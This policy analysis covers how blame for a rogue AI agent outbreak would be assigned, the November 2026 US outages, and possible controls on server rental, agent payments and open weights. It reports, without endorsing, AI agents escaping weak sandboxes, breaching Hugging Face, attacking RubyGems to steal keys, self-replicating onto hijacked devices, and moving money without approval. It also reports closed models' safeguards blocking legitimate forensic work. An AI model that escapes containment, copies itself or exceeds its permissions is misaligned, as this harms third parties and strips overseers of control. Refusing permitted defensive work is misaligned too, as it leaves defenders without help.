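An outbreak's effect on policy may depend more on what people think caused it than on how frightening it is. The obvious response is to arrest the culprit if a criminal launched the agents, but to limit what a company may build if it could not control its own models. Officials, companies and journalists would probably offer explanations like these within hours, long before investigators could tell which was correct.

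### Frames and causal stories

In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) described framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent. A complete frame contains a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. These parts tend to appear together, so people who accept a particular cause are usually close to accepting the remedy.

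In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone explained why people fight so hard over causes. She sorted explanations by whether somebody guided the action and whether somebody intended the result. An assault is both guided and intended. Carelessness is guided, but its result is unintended. An accident is neither, and Stone's examples include bad weather and machines that run amok. The fourth category, mechanical cause, covers harm that somebody intends but leaves to a machine or a person following orders, as when a criminal releases a computer worm.

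Victims usually argue that what happened was not an accident, because nobody is held responsible for an accident, and the people they accuse argue that it was. Stone thought an explanation was more likely to prevail if prominent people promoted it, if it fitted widely held values and if its remedy did not radically redistribute power or wealth. The last condition would make it harder to blame an outbreak on the whole enterprise of building powerful AI.

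The same outbreak could fit at least five frames, each with different American institutions in charge.

| Frame | Who would probably lead | Likely remedy | What the remedy could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | FBI and Justice Department | Prosecute whoever launched the agents | Copies that keep running after the arrest |
| Foreign attack | Intelligence agencies, State Department and Treasury | Sanctions or retaliation | Mistakes by American companies |
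| Company negligence | Courts, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission | Damages and orders to improve security | Agents that even a careful company could not contain |
| Product defect | Courts, and a safety regulator if one covers the product | Patches, recalls and compensation | Open-weight models, which nobody can recall |
| Loss of control | No established agency | Limits on training and releasing capable agents | The person whose crime or mistake started the outbreak |

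The loss-of-control explanation starts at a disadvantage because no official has a standing duty to act on it, whereas a prosecutor can open a hacking case the day an outbreak becomes known. Bills in Congress would make the Department of Energy or the Department of Homeland Security responsible for loss of control, and the White House has a Super Intelligence Task Force under Jay Clayton, but none of these bodies has experience or settled powers comparable to the FBI's in criminal cases.

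Existing law tends to blame whoever used the agent. Dickinson Wright points out that the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, so a company cannot easily argue that its agent acted alone. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer. Hacking laws often require proof of intent, but victims who cannot prove it can argue negligence or a defective product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim against a chatbot company proceed.

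Companies also try to assign blame in advance by contract. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the largest AI providers has rewritten its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause could shift the cost from the provider to its customer, but it would not normally bind a stranger whose server the agent broke into.

### Tracing an agent that has no operator

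To place a self-sustaining agent in one of these frames, investigators would need to know which model it runs on, who released the model, who started the agent and whether anyone still directs it.

Investigators would look for the model on an infected machine. If the machine holds the weights, they can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the hashes of published models. A match is close to conclusive. But compressing or retraining a model changes its hash, and specialists would then have to compare the weights directly. If the agent instead calls a model over the internet, the machine may show which service the agent contacts. Only that service can identify the account used, and the account may be stolen.

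Identifying a model usually identifies its developer, but developers of open-weight models rarely know who is running them. The developer's nationality is even weaker evidence of who is responsible. Freedom Bunker reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds sent Clayton a letter in November citing a test in which a Chinese model, Qwen, tried to connect to a server in China. The senators accepted that this did not establish deliberate malice. Palisade's self-copying agent also ran on Qwen, but Americans had started it.

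To find whoever launched the agent, investigators would have to trace the infection back from copy to copy. Internet providers and hosting companies may have records of the connections, but many delete them after weeks or months, and a cheap TV box may keep none. The Toronto worm reached seven generations. If investigators had an 80% chance of reconstructing each step, independent of the others, they would trace all seven about 21% of the time (0.8^7). They could also start from other copies, but the routes merge near the beginning, where the records are oldest and most likely to be gone. The agent's instruction file might be a better clue, if the copies still carry it.

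To test whether anyone is still in charge, investigators could watch for incoming commands, or for money moving from the agents' accounts to a person's wallet. They could also block every channel an operator might be using and see whether the agents keep operating. Finding a command would prove that someone is in charge, but finding none would be inconclusive, because an operator might simply not be sending any.

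Much of this evidence belongs to companies that might share the blame. An AI company has records of what its agents did, and a cloud company has records of who rented the machines, but neither has an obvious interest in publishing them. Governments can obtain more evidence than outside researchers because they have subpoenas and intelligence agencies, but they still took nearly eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya.

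The public can go months without an answer about what was to blame for an attack. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, the registry for packages written in the Ruby programming language, to stop accepting new accounts. Independent researchers later tied the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, which had also tried to steal the keys that programs use to access online services. On 9 November, about six months after the attack, Dickinson Wright wrote that OpenAI had said it was investigating.

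The researchers pointed to code that looked machine-written and to package names containing "oai". Both clues are fairly weak on their own, since anyone can put those letters in a name and another company's model could have written the code. The timing is suggestive, because that same month OpenAI's staff noticed that its models had reached the internet. OpenAI could probably settle the matter by checking its logs.

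RubyGems did not need to know who was responsible to block new accounts, but the delay in identifying the culprit mattered more for everyone else. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's agents were attacking outsiders about two months before they broke into Hugging Face, and officials could have demanded an explanation in May if they had known.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November, several large American computer systems failed within days of each other. No one has shown that any of the failures was a rogue AI outbreak, but people argued over AI's part in them before investigators had finished.

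Microsoft's email failed first, on 12 November, and was down for almost 24 hours. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* traces the failure to a defect in an earlier fix to the company's gateway servers. The defect caused no trouble until newer hardware increased the load. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, then moved onto the same servers while some were already short of capacity. As servers failed, their traffic overloaded the others. Microsoft called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI".

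The next afternoon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off across the country for nearly five hours. Three days earlier, it had announced that it was extending an AI planning tool to all 22 of its main control centres, so the tool was an obvious suspect. But Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that officials and the tool's developer denied it was involved. The physical evidence also suggested another cause. A contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a router at a radio site in Arkansas, and the network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the network stabilized after L3Harris blocked that site and another in Texas.

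On 16 November a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and a fault in the system that calculates an aircraft's final weight delayed United Airlines' departures. The National Security Agency's classified network and Apple's payment service also had outages that week.

That evening Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News that AI might be responsible. He was repeating a theory from a technology expert he would not name, that programs able to write and repair their own code were overwhelming older systems. Mullin offered no technical evidence. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Trump White House is starting to admit* that in the same interview Mullin said he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack and called the incidents "all individually unrelated". The article's headline nevertheless described readers' bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack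 from rogue AI".

Two days later, the Washington Sun reported a different explanation. According to three unnamed people, bank executives and the National Security Agency had told members of Congress that rushed software fixes were to blame. AI models had found so many flaws in the organizations' systems that staff were installing patches faster than the systems could handle. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, has not independently verified the report but gives a figure that makes it plausible. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

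Others then supported the patching theory on the record. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to the National Security Agency's outage and the banks' problems (Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*). Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed recent banking glitches on AI-related security patching done in real time (Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). His bank had hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

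These accounts may not be independent, since Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee and his staff may have heard the same briefings. The explanation also suits the banks, because breaking something while hurrying to protect customers looks better than breaking it through carelessness. Moynihan's statement does not establish what went wrong at Chase.

| Outage | Most specific explanation | What is known about AI's part by early December |
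|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12–13 November | Hidden defect, shifted traffic and reduced capacity | Microsoft ruled it out in its own preliminary account |
| FAA, 13 November | Faulty router installation and configuration | Officials denied any, and the router evidence is strong |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug, which an FBI official traced to that day's release | Hurried patching is plausible but unconfirmed |
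| United Airlines, 16 November | Fault in the aircraft weight system | No evidence of any |
| National Security Agency, same week | Botched patches, according to Warner's office | Indirect, if that account is right |

"AI caused the outages" could therefore mean that agents broke in, that AI tools running inside the systems failed, or that AI found flaws which people then fixed badly. The evidence supports only the last of these, and only for some of the outages. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) correctly gives hurried updates as the reported cause, but someone who saw only the headline could easily assume one of the other meanings. The remedies also differ, since better containment of agents would not help a bank that needs more time to test its patches.

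Even people who accept the patching explanation can disagree about who is at fault. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the tool may not predict what else a fix will break and that the person approving the fix sees only a recommendation. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance thought the disruption was a necessary phase, like closing a cracked bridge for repairs before it collapses.

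The FAA case shows that people can agree on what broke but disagree about whom to blame. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris said two types of router were incompatible and asked the manufacturer for a software change. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress that a technician had struggled with a faulty fibre line and "ultimately forced it through", according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* adds that Cisco, which made one type of router, accused L3Harris of putting the other type in the wrong part of the network. The maker of that other type said its product had worked as the contractor configured it.

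The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, complained that L3Harris would not hand over its logs, while L3Harris said it had given the FAA full access. This dispute came three weeks after a failure in which everybody knew the contractor, the site and the technician's employer. After an AI outbreak, officials might have the same dispute without knowing which company to ask for logs.

Duffy also used the ground stop to argue for more money to modernize air traffic control. He had asked for $50 billion on 13 October, a month before the failure. Cantwell and Rounds used their letter to call for more AI-run cyber defence and for security standards for agents. Both moves are consistent with Stone's view that people often choose the explanation that fits a solution they already favour.

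### The argument over "rogue"

Calling an agent "rogue" implies that it turned against its owner. Some researchers think this understates the owner's responsibility. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said OpenAI's agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" inside sandboxes with very lax security, and that they communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, called the Hugging Face breach negligence, even though he sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. Gulf News reported both comments in *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*.

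Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, worries more about where such behaviour could lead. He told Gulf News that an agent willing to bend rules to finish a task might arrange to run on rented or hijacked hardware, and then "there's no one to turn you off". His scenario does not depend on the agent having a grudge or even an aim of its own.

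John Thickstun of Cornell University replied in the same article that a takeover of the internet was unlikely soon, because the most capable models need huge data centres. He said he would take the fear more seriously if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. The Palisade and Toronto experiments provide some, but the models that spread were much smaller than those that need huge data centres.

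Misra and Aguirre disagree less than the word "misalignment" makes it seem. An agent can do what its training rewarded and still do something its developer never wanted, which is much of what AI safety researchers mean by misalignment. OpenAI attributed the July breach to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", in a statement that Dickinson Wright quotes. The breach supports both views, because OpenAI had missed warning signs and no engineer had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

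The two sides disagree about whether good containment would be enough. If it would, governments could require secure test environments and punish companies that neglect them. If more capable agents will keep finding ways out of well-built sandboxes, punishing negligence will come too late, and limits on the agents themselves make more sense. The 2026 incidents cannot settle the question because the test environments were poor. A breakout from a sandbox that independent engineers had inspected and approved would be much stronger evidence for Aguirre's side.

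Each label can also help the company involved. "Loss of control" sounds more alarming, but it can make a preventable failure look like one of Stone's machines running amok. "Negligence" exposes the company to lawsuits, but it implies that competent engineers could fix the problem and carry on. The nonprofit suing OpenAI in California has tried to block the first defense, arguing that the company cannot avoid the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it".

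### Accepting some bad outcomes

People can also admit that AI caused a harm but argue that it should be tolerated. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explicitly argued for accepting some bad outcomes from AI when he spoke to Politico in October 2026. OpenAI was acting more cautiously at the time than his remarks might suggest. It had slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards, and it now cites both decisions in its defence against the California lawsuit.

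Tolerating some harm from AI agents can be defended, because societies accept road deaths for the sake of driving, and a rule that allowed no harm from agents would amount to a ban. But drivers share both the benefits and the risks of driving, whereas RubyGems and Hugging Face never agreed to be part of a test. Tolerance also depends on knowing roughly how much harm there is, and if the researchers are right about RubyGems, people spent months believing that an attack by AI agents was an ordinary one.

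## Could governments restrict compute rental, agent payments and open weights?

A self-sustaining agent needs a model and a computer to run it on, and if it rents the computer it also needs money. Officials who could not find every copy of a rogue agent might try to cut off one of these, whatever they blamed for the outbreak. They could restrict the publication of open-weight models, stop agents from moving money, or make cloud companies verify who rents their servers. The Commerce Department drafted a rule on cloud customers in 2024, banks began restricting agents in 2026 without waiting for a law, and the AI industry spent much of that year arguing about open weights.

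### Checking who rents servers

Many cloud companies will rent a server within minutes to anyone with a working payment card, without the identity checks that banks have had to make for decades. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to write a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies. He was worried about foreign hackers who rented American servers and abandoned them before investigators could trace them. The order's text, reposted in Beaufort County Now's *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, lists what companies would have to record about a foreign customer, including a national identification number, an address and the source of payment.

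Commerce took three years to propose a rule. By then President Biden had issued his own order on AI, and the draft of 29 January 2024 implemented parts of both orders. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the rule would have covered American cloud companies and the foreign firms that resell their services. Those companies would also have had to report foreign customers whose work could produce a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*.

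Cloud companies would have paid for these checks and probably passed the cost on to their customers. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* mentions audits, advance government approval of identity checks, and civil and criminal penalties. i2Coalition, an industry group, objected to parts of the draft. It argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that companies should be able to rely on customers' own statements about the AI models they were training. Relying on those statements would be cheap, but criminals could lie about what they were training.

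The rule then stalled. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 and directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any action under it that conflicted with his own AI policy (order text reproduced by CustomsMobile). This weakened the basis for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks also rested on Trump's own order from 2021. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version by December 2026, almost six years after Trump asked for one. In March 2026 it also withdrew a broader draft rule that would have required American approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026)).

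After an outbreak, Commerce could move much faster. The 2021 order draws on the same emergency powers that presidents use for most economic sanctions, so Congress would not have to act. An agency with good reason to hurry can also put a rule into force before collecting public comments. Commerce moved quickly in November with its rule on Chinese developers renting restricted chips. Cloud companies would still need months to check their existing customers.

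Identity checks would force an agent that rented servers with money it had earned to use a false or stolen identity, or to find a person willing to open an account for it. Even an account under a false identity would leave a payment record that could help investigators find whoever launched the agent. But the 2024 draft rule required identity records only for foreign customers, so an agent with a stolen American identity would face fewer checks. An agent could also rent from a foreign company that the rule didn't cover.

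Agents on hijacked devices would escape the rule. An agent that takes over a television or router does not open an account or pay anyone, so no company has a customer to check. The internet provider knows which household pays for the connection but not which programs are running there. Criminals already trade stolen cloud accounts, which create a similar gap because the name on file belongs to the victim.

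The checks could still limit how capable rogue agents became, even if they did not limit the number of agents. Cheap devices like Anthropic's TV boxes cannot run the most capable models. If agents could not rent powerful machines, they would have to hijack them, and companies usually secure expensive servers better than households secure their devices.

### Keeping agents away from money

Banks restricted AI agents in the autumn of 2026 without any new law. Some customers had given AI assistants their usernames and passwords, and the assistants were logging in as the account holders. On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that "you don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them", according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*. On 22 October, Axios and Reuters reported that several large banks were blocking outside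 agents from making transactions.

The restrictions varied by bank, but many let agents read information but not move money. Citi let customers share balances and other data through approved companies. JPMorgan allowed similar access through connecting services such as Plaid, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). The brokerage Charles Schwab was building connections that would let agents check balances and do research. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Schwab was blocking only "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week. Bank of America wanted a human to authorize any money leaving an account.

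There was little evidence of harm when the banks acted. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed report of customers losing money through the activity that Axios and Reuters described. Morgan Stanley had seen no rogue agents on its systems. Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026) describes a more alarming case, in which an agent reset a customer's password, changed which accounts could approve transfers and moved $100,000 without the customer's full approval. The law firm does not name the bank or the agent, so the case is hard to assess.

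Banks also had a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle savings to whichever account paid the most interest, and banks depend on customers who don't bother to move it themselves. The Paypers reports that bank shares came under pressure in September after Muse, an agent from Meta, topped the app download charts. Meta and OpenAI sell agents that handle money, so they would probably resist a permanent ban, as would customers who find the agents useful.

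In November banks also tightened control of their own agents. BNN Bloomberg's *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) traces this to the Hugging Face breach, after which several banks set up teams to examine their systems. Some banks limited how long an agent could run, kept passwords out of its reach and isolated test systems from daily operations. They also planned how to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down. These measures respond to the breach more directly than most of the bills in Congress because they address the weak test environments and exposed login details that OpenAI's agents exploited.

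A government could turn the banks' policies into law, but existing rules are poorly suited to agents. Jones Walker points out that Regulation E, the main federal rule on who bears the loss from an unauthorized electronic transfer, is based on the assumption that a person made the transfer. If a customer gives an agent a password and the agent exceeds its instructions, it is legally unclear who should pay. Banks also struggle to spot agents, which can hide identifying information and imitate a person's typing and clicking.

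The restrictions mainly protect customers' accounts from agents that customers have given access. An agent with no customer would need another source of money. Banks could block one possible source, theft from accounts, but not payments that never pass through a bank.

### Lessons from the spam trade

Payment controls have worked against spam before. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues studied everything a spammer needed to make a sale, from web addresses to delivery. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months and placed more than 100 orders with the advertised shops to see which banks received the money. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, replica goods and software in the study.

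Banks were a good target because they were hard to replace. If somebody blocked a shop's web address, its owner could buy another in minutes for a few dollars. A new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, could take days or weeks to arrange and cost far more, and few banks would take the risk of providing one.

Software and drug companies soon put this into practice. They bought goods from the shops, identified the bank behind each sale and complained to Visa or MasterCard. The card networks could fine a bank that kept serving such a shop, so banks closed the accounts. *Priceless* (2012), by Damon McCoy and colleagues, found that persistent complaints badly damaged the trade in counterfeit software and hurt many online pharmacies. One seller complained on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Some sellers found new banks or screened their buyers to avoid test purchases,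 but the screening also turned away genuine customers. The campaign needed no new law, because the card networks could enforce their own contracts.

Cryptocurrency makes the same approach less promising against AI agents. Spammers needed card payments because ordinary shoppers paid by card. An agent could mine cryptocurrency, as the Alibaba-linked researchers' agent did, or demand a ransom in it. It could create its own wallet without a bank, and nobody could close the wallet after a complaint. If a hosting company accepted cryptocurrency, the agent could pay for hosting without converting its earnings into dollars.

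Stablecoins are cryptocurrency tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar, and the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them. In June 2026 five American financial agencies proposed that stablecoin issuers verify the identity of their account holders, according to RegAlert's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026). An agent that received stablecoins from somebody else might never open an account with the issuer, but the issuer could still freeze its tokens once investigators had identified its wallet. Bitcoin has no issuer, but officials can act against the services that move or exchange it, although the Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash, a tool for hiding where cryptocurrency came from, suffered setbacks in court.

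### Why nobody can recall open weights

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off a model that stays on its developer's computers. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a company warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. Two weeks later, Commerce let some trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the directive entirely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*.

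The directive had a weak legal basis. Commerce treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never see the model's weights. They send a question and get an answer, which looks more like a service than a transfer of technology. One customer sued, but the directive had already taken effect, and it stopped the model for 18 days despite the legal doubts.

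No such order could stop an open-weight model, because everyone who downloads the weights has a complete working copy that does not need to contact the developer. A government could make Hugging Face delete its copy, but this would only stop new downloads from that site. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can bypass a published model's safeguards by retraining it. Export controls might still work at some chokepoints, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues.

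Governments could try to restrict the next release instead. In the United States, this would probably need a new law. American export rules exempt software that its makers have published widely. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025, the first to control the export of model weights, also exempted weights that anyone could download, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong. The Trump administration rescinded that rule four months later. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to require licences for developing or distributing AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. He could easily revise the order after an outbreak, but that would not give him a power Congress had never granted. Publishers could also argue that a ban violated their right to free speech.

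### What limits on new releases would achieve

A worldwide halt to new open-weight releases would keep rogue agents from switching to newer, better open models, but it would not remove any agents. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AISI estimated the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If closed models kept improving at the same pace, the gap would grow to 16 to 19 months after a year of the halt. Defenders could use that time, and better models than the agents had, to find and fix flaws. The real gap would be smaller, since people would keep improving the models that were already public, and a thief might steal a newer one.

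A halt by the United States alone would achieve very little, because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. In July, Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, ranked Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, third among all models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories "the global default" for open weights. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* reports that open models handled 54% of the text passing through Vercel's AI Gateway, a service for software developers, on 25 August, mostly because of Chinese models. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and the figure covers one service on one day, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

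Qwen and GLM-5.2, which researchers used in the replication experiments, are also Chinese, so both would still be available if Congress banned American companies from publishing weights. If it banned Americans from using Chinese models, a rogue agent or a criminal would ignore the ban.

Uren reports that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on its companies' AI technology, including open-weight models. He expects China and the United States to end the frequent release of powerful open models, China because it does not want to let the public cause chaos and the United States because it wants to protect its companies' investments. Each government could act on these motives without trusting the other, but if only one did, developers in the other country could still supply the world with open models.

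### The fight over open models in 2026

The American dispute over open weights was mostly about competition with China and only partly about rogue agents. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training its models on answers secretly collected from American ones, a technique called distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. But punishing Moonshot would not stop an agent already running on its Kimi model, and officials might object less to an equally dangerous model trained honestly.

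American companies disagreed about restricting open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a letter in July, signed by two dozen companies and groups including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, that warned against "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia has an interest in open models because people who run their own models need chips. Companies that sell access to closed models have an interest in restricting open ones. Uren cites an Axios source close to the administration who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobbied for a ban on open weights every three to five months.

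Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that open models discourage investment in more advanced ones and could leave the state providing AI as a public service, which he called "full AI communism" (International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*). The essay replies that customers will keep paying for the best closed models if they are worth their price, and that if customers switch, that is ordinary competition. The reply is fair as economics, but neither argument addresses whether a developer should publish a model that can copy itself.

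Advocates of open models can make a better argument from the Hugging Face breach. When the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to another company. A ban on open weights would take this tool away from defenders, while attackers could keep their old copies. AI companies could reduce the problem by giving verified defenders less restricted versions of their closed models, but a small company under attack might not get approval in time.

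Just Security argues that if American companies stopped publishing open models, universities, start-ups and many governments, which cannot afford to build advanced models, would turn to Chinese ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks like any other AI company. Since nobody can recall the files once they are published, this could mean testing beforehand whether a model can replicate itself. The Manhattan Institute wants AI companies to regularly publish open versions of their models, once those versions pass independent tests, in return for legal permission to cooperate on security.

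Congress leaned towards promoting open models. In early September it advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would encourage the use of American open models and require regular public warnings about models from foreign adversaries (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). A warning might persuade a hospital to choose a different model, but it would not affect a rogue agent. Senators were also negotiating a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The power to block models could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous one, if officials tested the model before its release and the final text covered open weights.

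### Is the easiest measure the most useful?

The ranking below is a judgement about how easily the United States could adopt each measure, with 1 the easiest.

| Measure | Before an outbreak | After an outbreak | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting agents' payments | 1: banks are already doing it under their own contracts | 1: banks and stablecoin issuers could freeze known accounts within days | Agents that need no money, or use cryptocurrency without an issuer |
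| Checking who rents servers | 2: Commerce has a draft and the power, but has not finished the rule | 2: a rule could come within weeks, and full checks within months | Hijacked devices, stolen accounts and foreign cloud companies |
| Restricting new open weights | 3: the government lacks clear power and faces strong opposition | 3: Congress might act, but only on models not yet published | Every model already released, and foreign developers |

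An outbreak would probably not change the order in which the three measures are adopted, though it could make all of them easier to adopt. Payment restrictions come first because banks can impose them without anyone's permission and have their own reasons to do so. Because banks act for those reasons, the restrictions mainly protect banks and their customers. They would do little against agents that run on hijacked devices and don't need to make payments.

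A measure with large gaps could still end an outbreak. Suppose each copy of an agent sets up an average of 1.3 successors before somebody removes it, 0.5 on rented servers and 0.8 on hijacked machines. If identity checks stopped every rental, only 0.8 would be left, and the population would shrink. If they stopped half the rentals, 1.05 would be left, and the population would still grow slowly. If 1.1 of the 1.3 successors were on hijacked machines, even perfect checks would fail. Agents might also respond to the checks by hijacking more machines, so these figures are the best case for the checks.

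Checks on who rents servers are probably the most useful of the three restrictions for a country acting alone. They would affect agents that need powerful hardware, which are the ones most likely to do serious harm, and they would leave records for investigators. The Commerce Department could finish its rule before an outbreak. It could also extend the rule to American customers, although that would probably require new authority and many more people would certainly object.

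Limits on open weights could matter more if China adopted them too, because they would affect what agents on any machine could do. But governments would have to adopt them before anyone releases a model that can sustain itself, when the public has the least reason to demand them. If officials waited for an outbreak to justify the limits, they would protect people only from later models.

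## How do hurried responses to technology crises go wrong?

Officials who write rules soon after a crisis are prone to four mistakes. They use whatever legal power they already have, even if it fits the problem badly. They target the most visible party, who may not be responsible. They draft too broadly, because nobody yet knows exactly what to prohibit. They keep the new powers after the crisis has passed.

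The economist Robert Higgs called this last habit a ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the American government grew in each major war and depression of the 20th century and then shrank only partway back. For example, employers still deduct income tax from wages under a system Congress introduced in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War.

The cases below show how each of these mistakes happens and how long it takes to correct. They are a poor basis for estimating how common the mistakes are, because researchers study failed rules more than successful ones.

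### A hacking law that kept growing

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into the computer that controls America's nuclear weapons, mistakes it for a game and nearly starts a world war. President Reagan watched it at Camp David and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether the plot was possible. The next year Congress passed the first major federal law on computer crime, which became the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

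The 1984 law was fairly narrow, though people often blame the film for the act's broad scope. According to Berris's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023), the law protected only government computers and those holding national security or financial information. Congress began widening it in 1986, after the Justice Department complained that it made prosecutions difficult. A 1996 amendment replaced financial records with "any information of any kind", as NACDL's *CFAA Background* explains, and just reading the information counted as obtaining it. Courts now apply the act to any computer connected to the internet, including some fitness trackers.

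The act punishes people who use a computer without authorization or exceed their authorization, but it never defines authorization. Several appeals courts decided that people could exceed it by using a computer for a purpose its owner had forbidden, even if they were allowed to use the computer. On that reading, an employee who checks sports scores at work against company policy might be committing a federal crime.

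Security researchers had more to fear than sports fans, because they look for flaws in other people's systems. In 2016 a group convened by the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, surveyed them about reporting flaws. Of the 414 respondents, 60% said the threat of legal action might deter them from working with a company to disclose a flaw, according to Dark Reading's *Inside The Vulnerability Disclosure Ecosystem*. But 92% took part in some form of disclosure, and the survey report called fear of legal action "not a barrier per se", according to Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation*. The law seems to have made researchers more cautious without stopping most of them from disclosing flaws.

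The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He had a valid login, but his department allowed him to use it only for police work. The court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorization, because he was entitled to access the database whatever his motive. Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* quotes the majority as writing that the government's reading would criminalize a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". The dissenters compared Van Buren to someone who has permission to enter land for one purpose and uses it for another.

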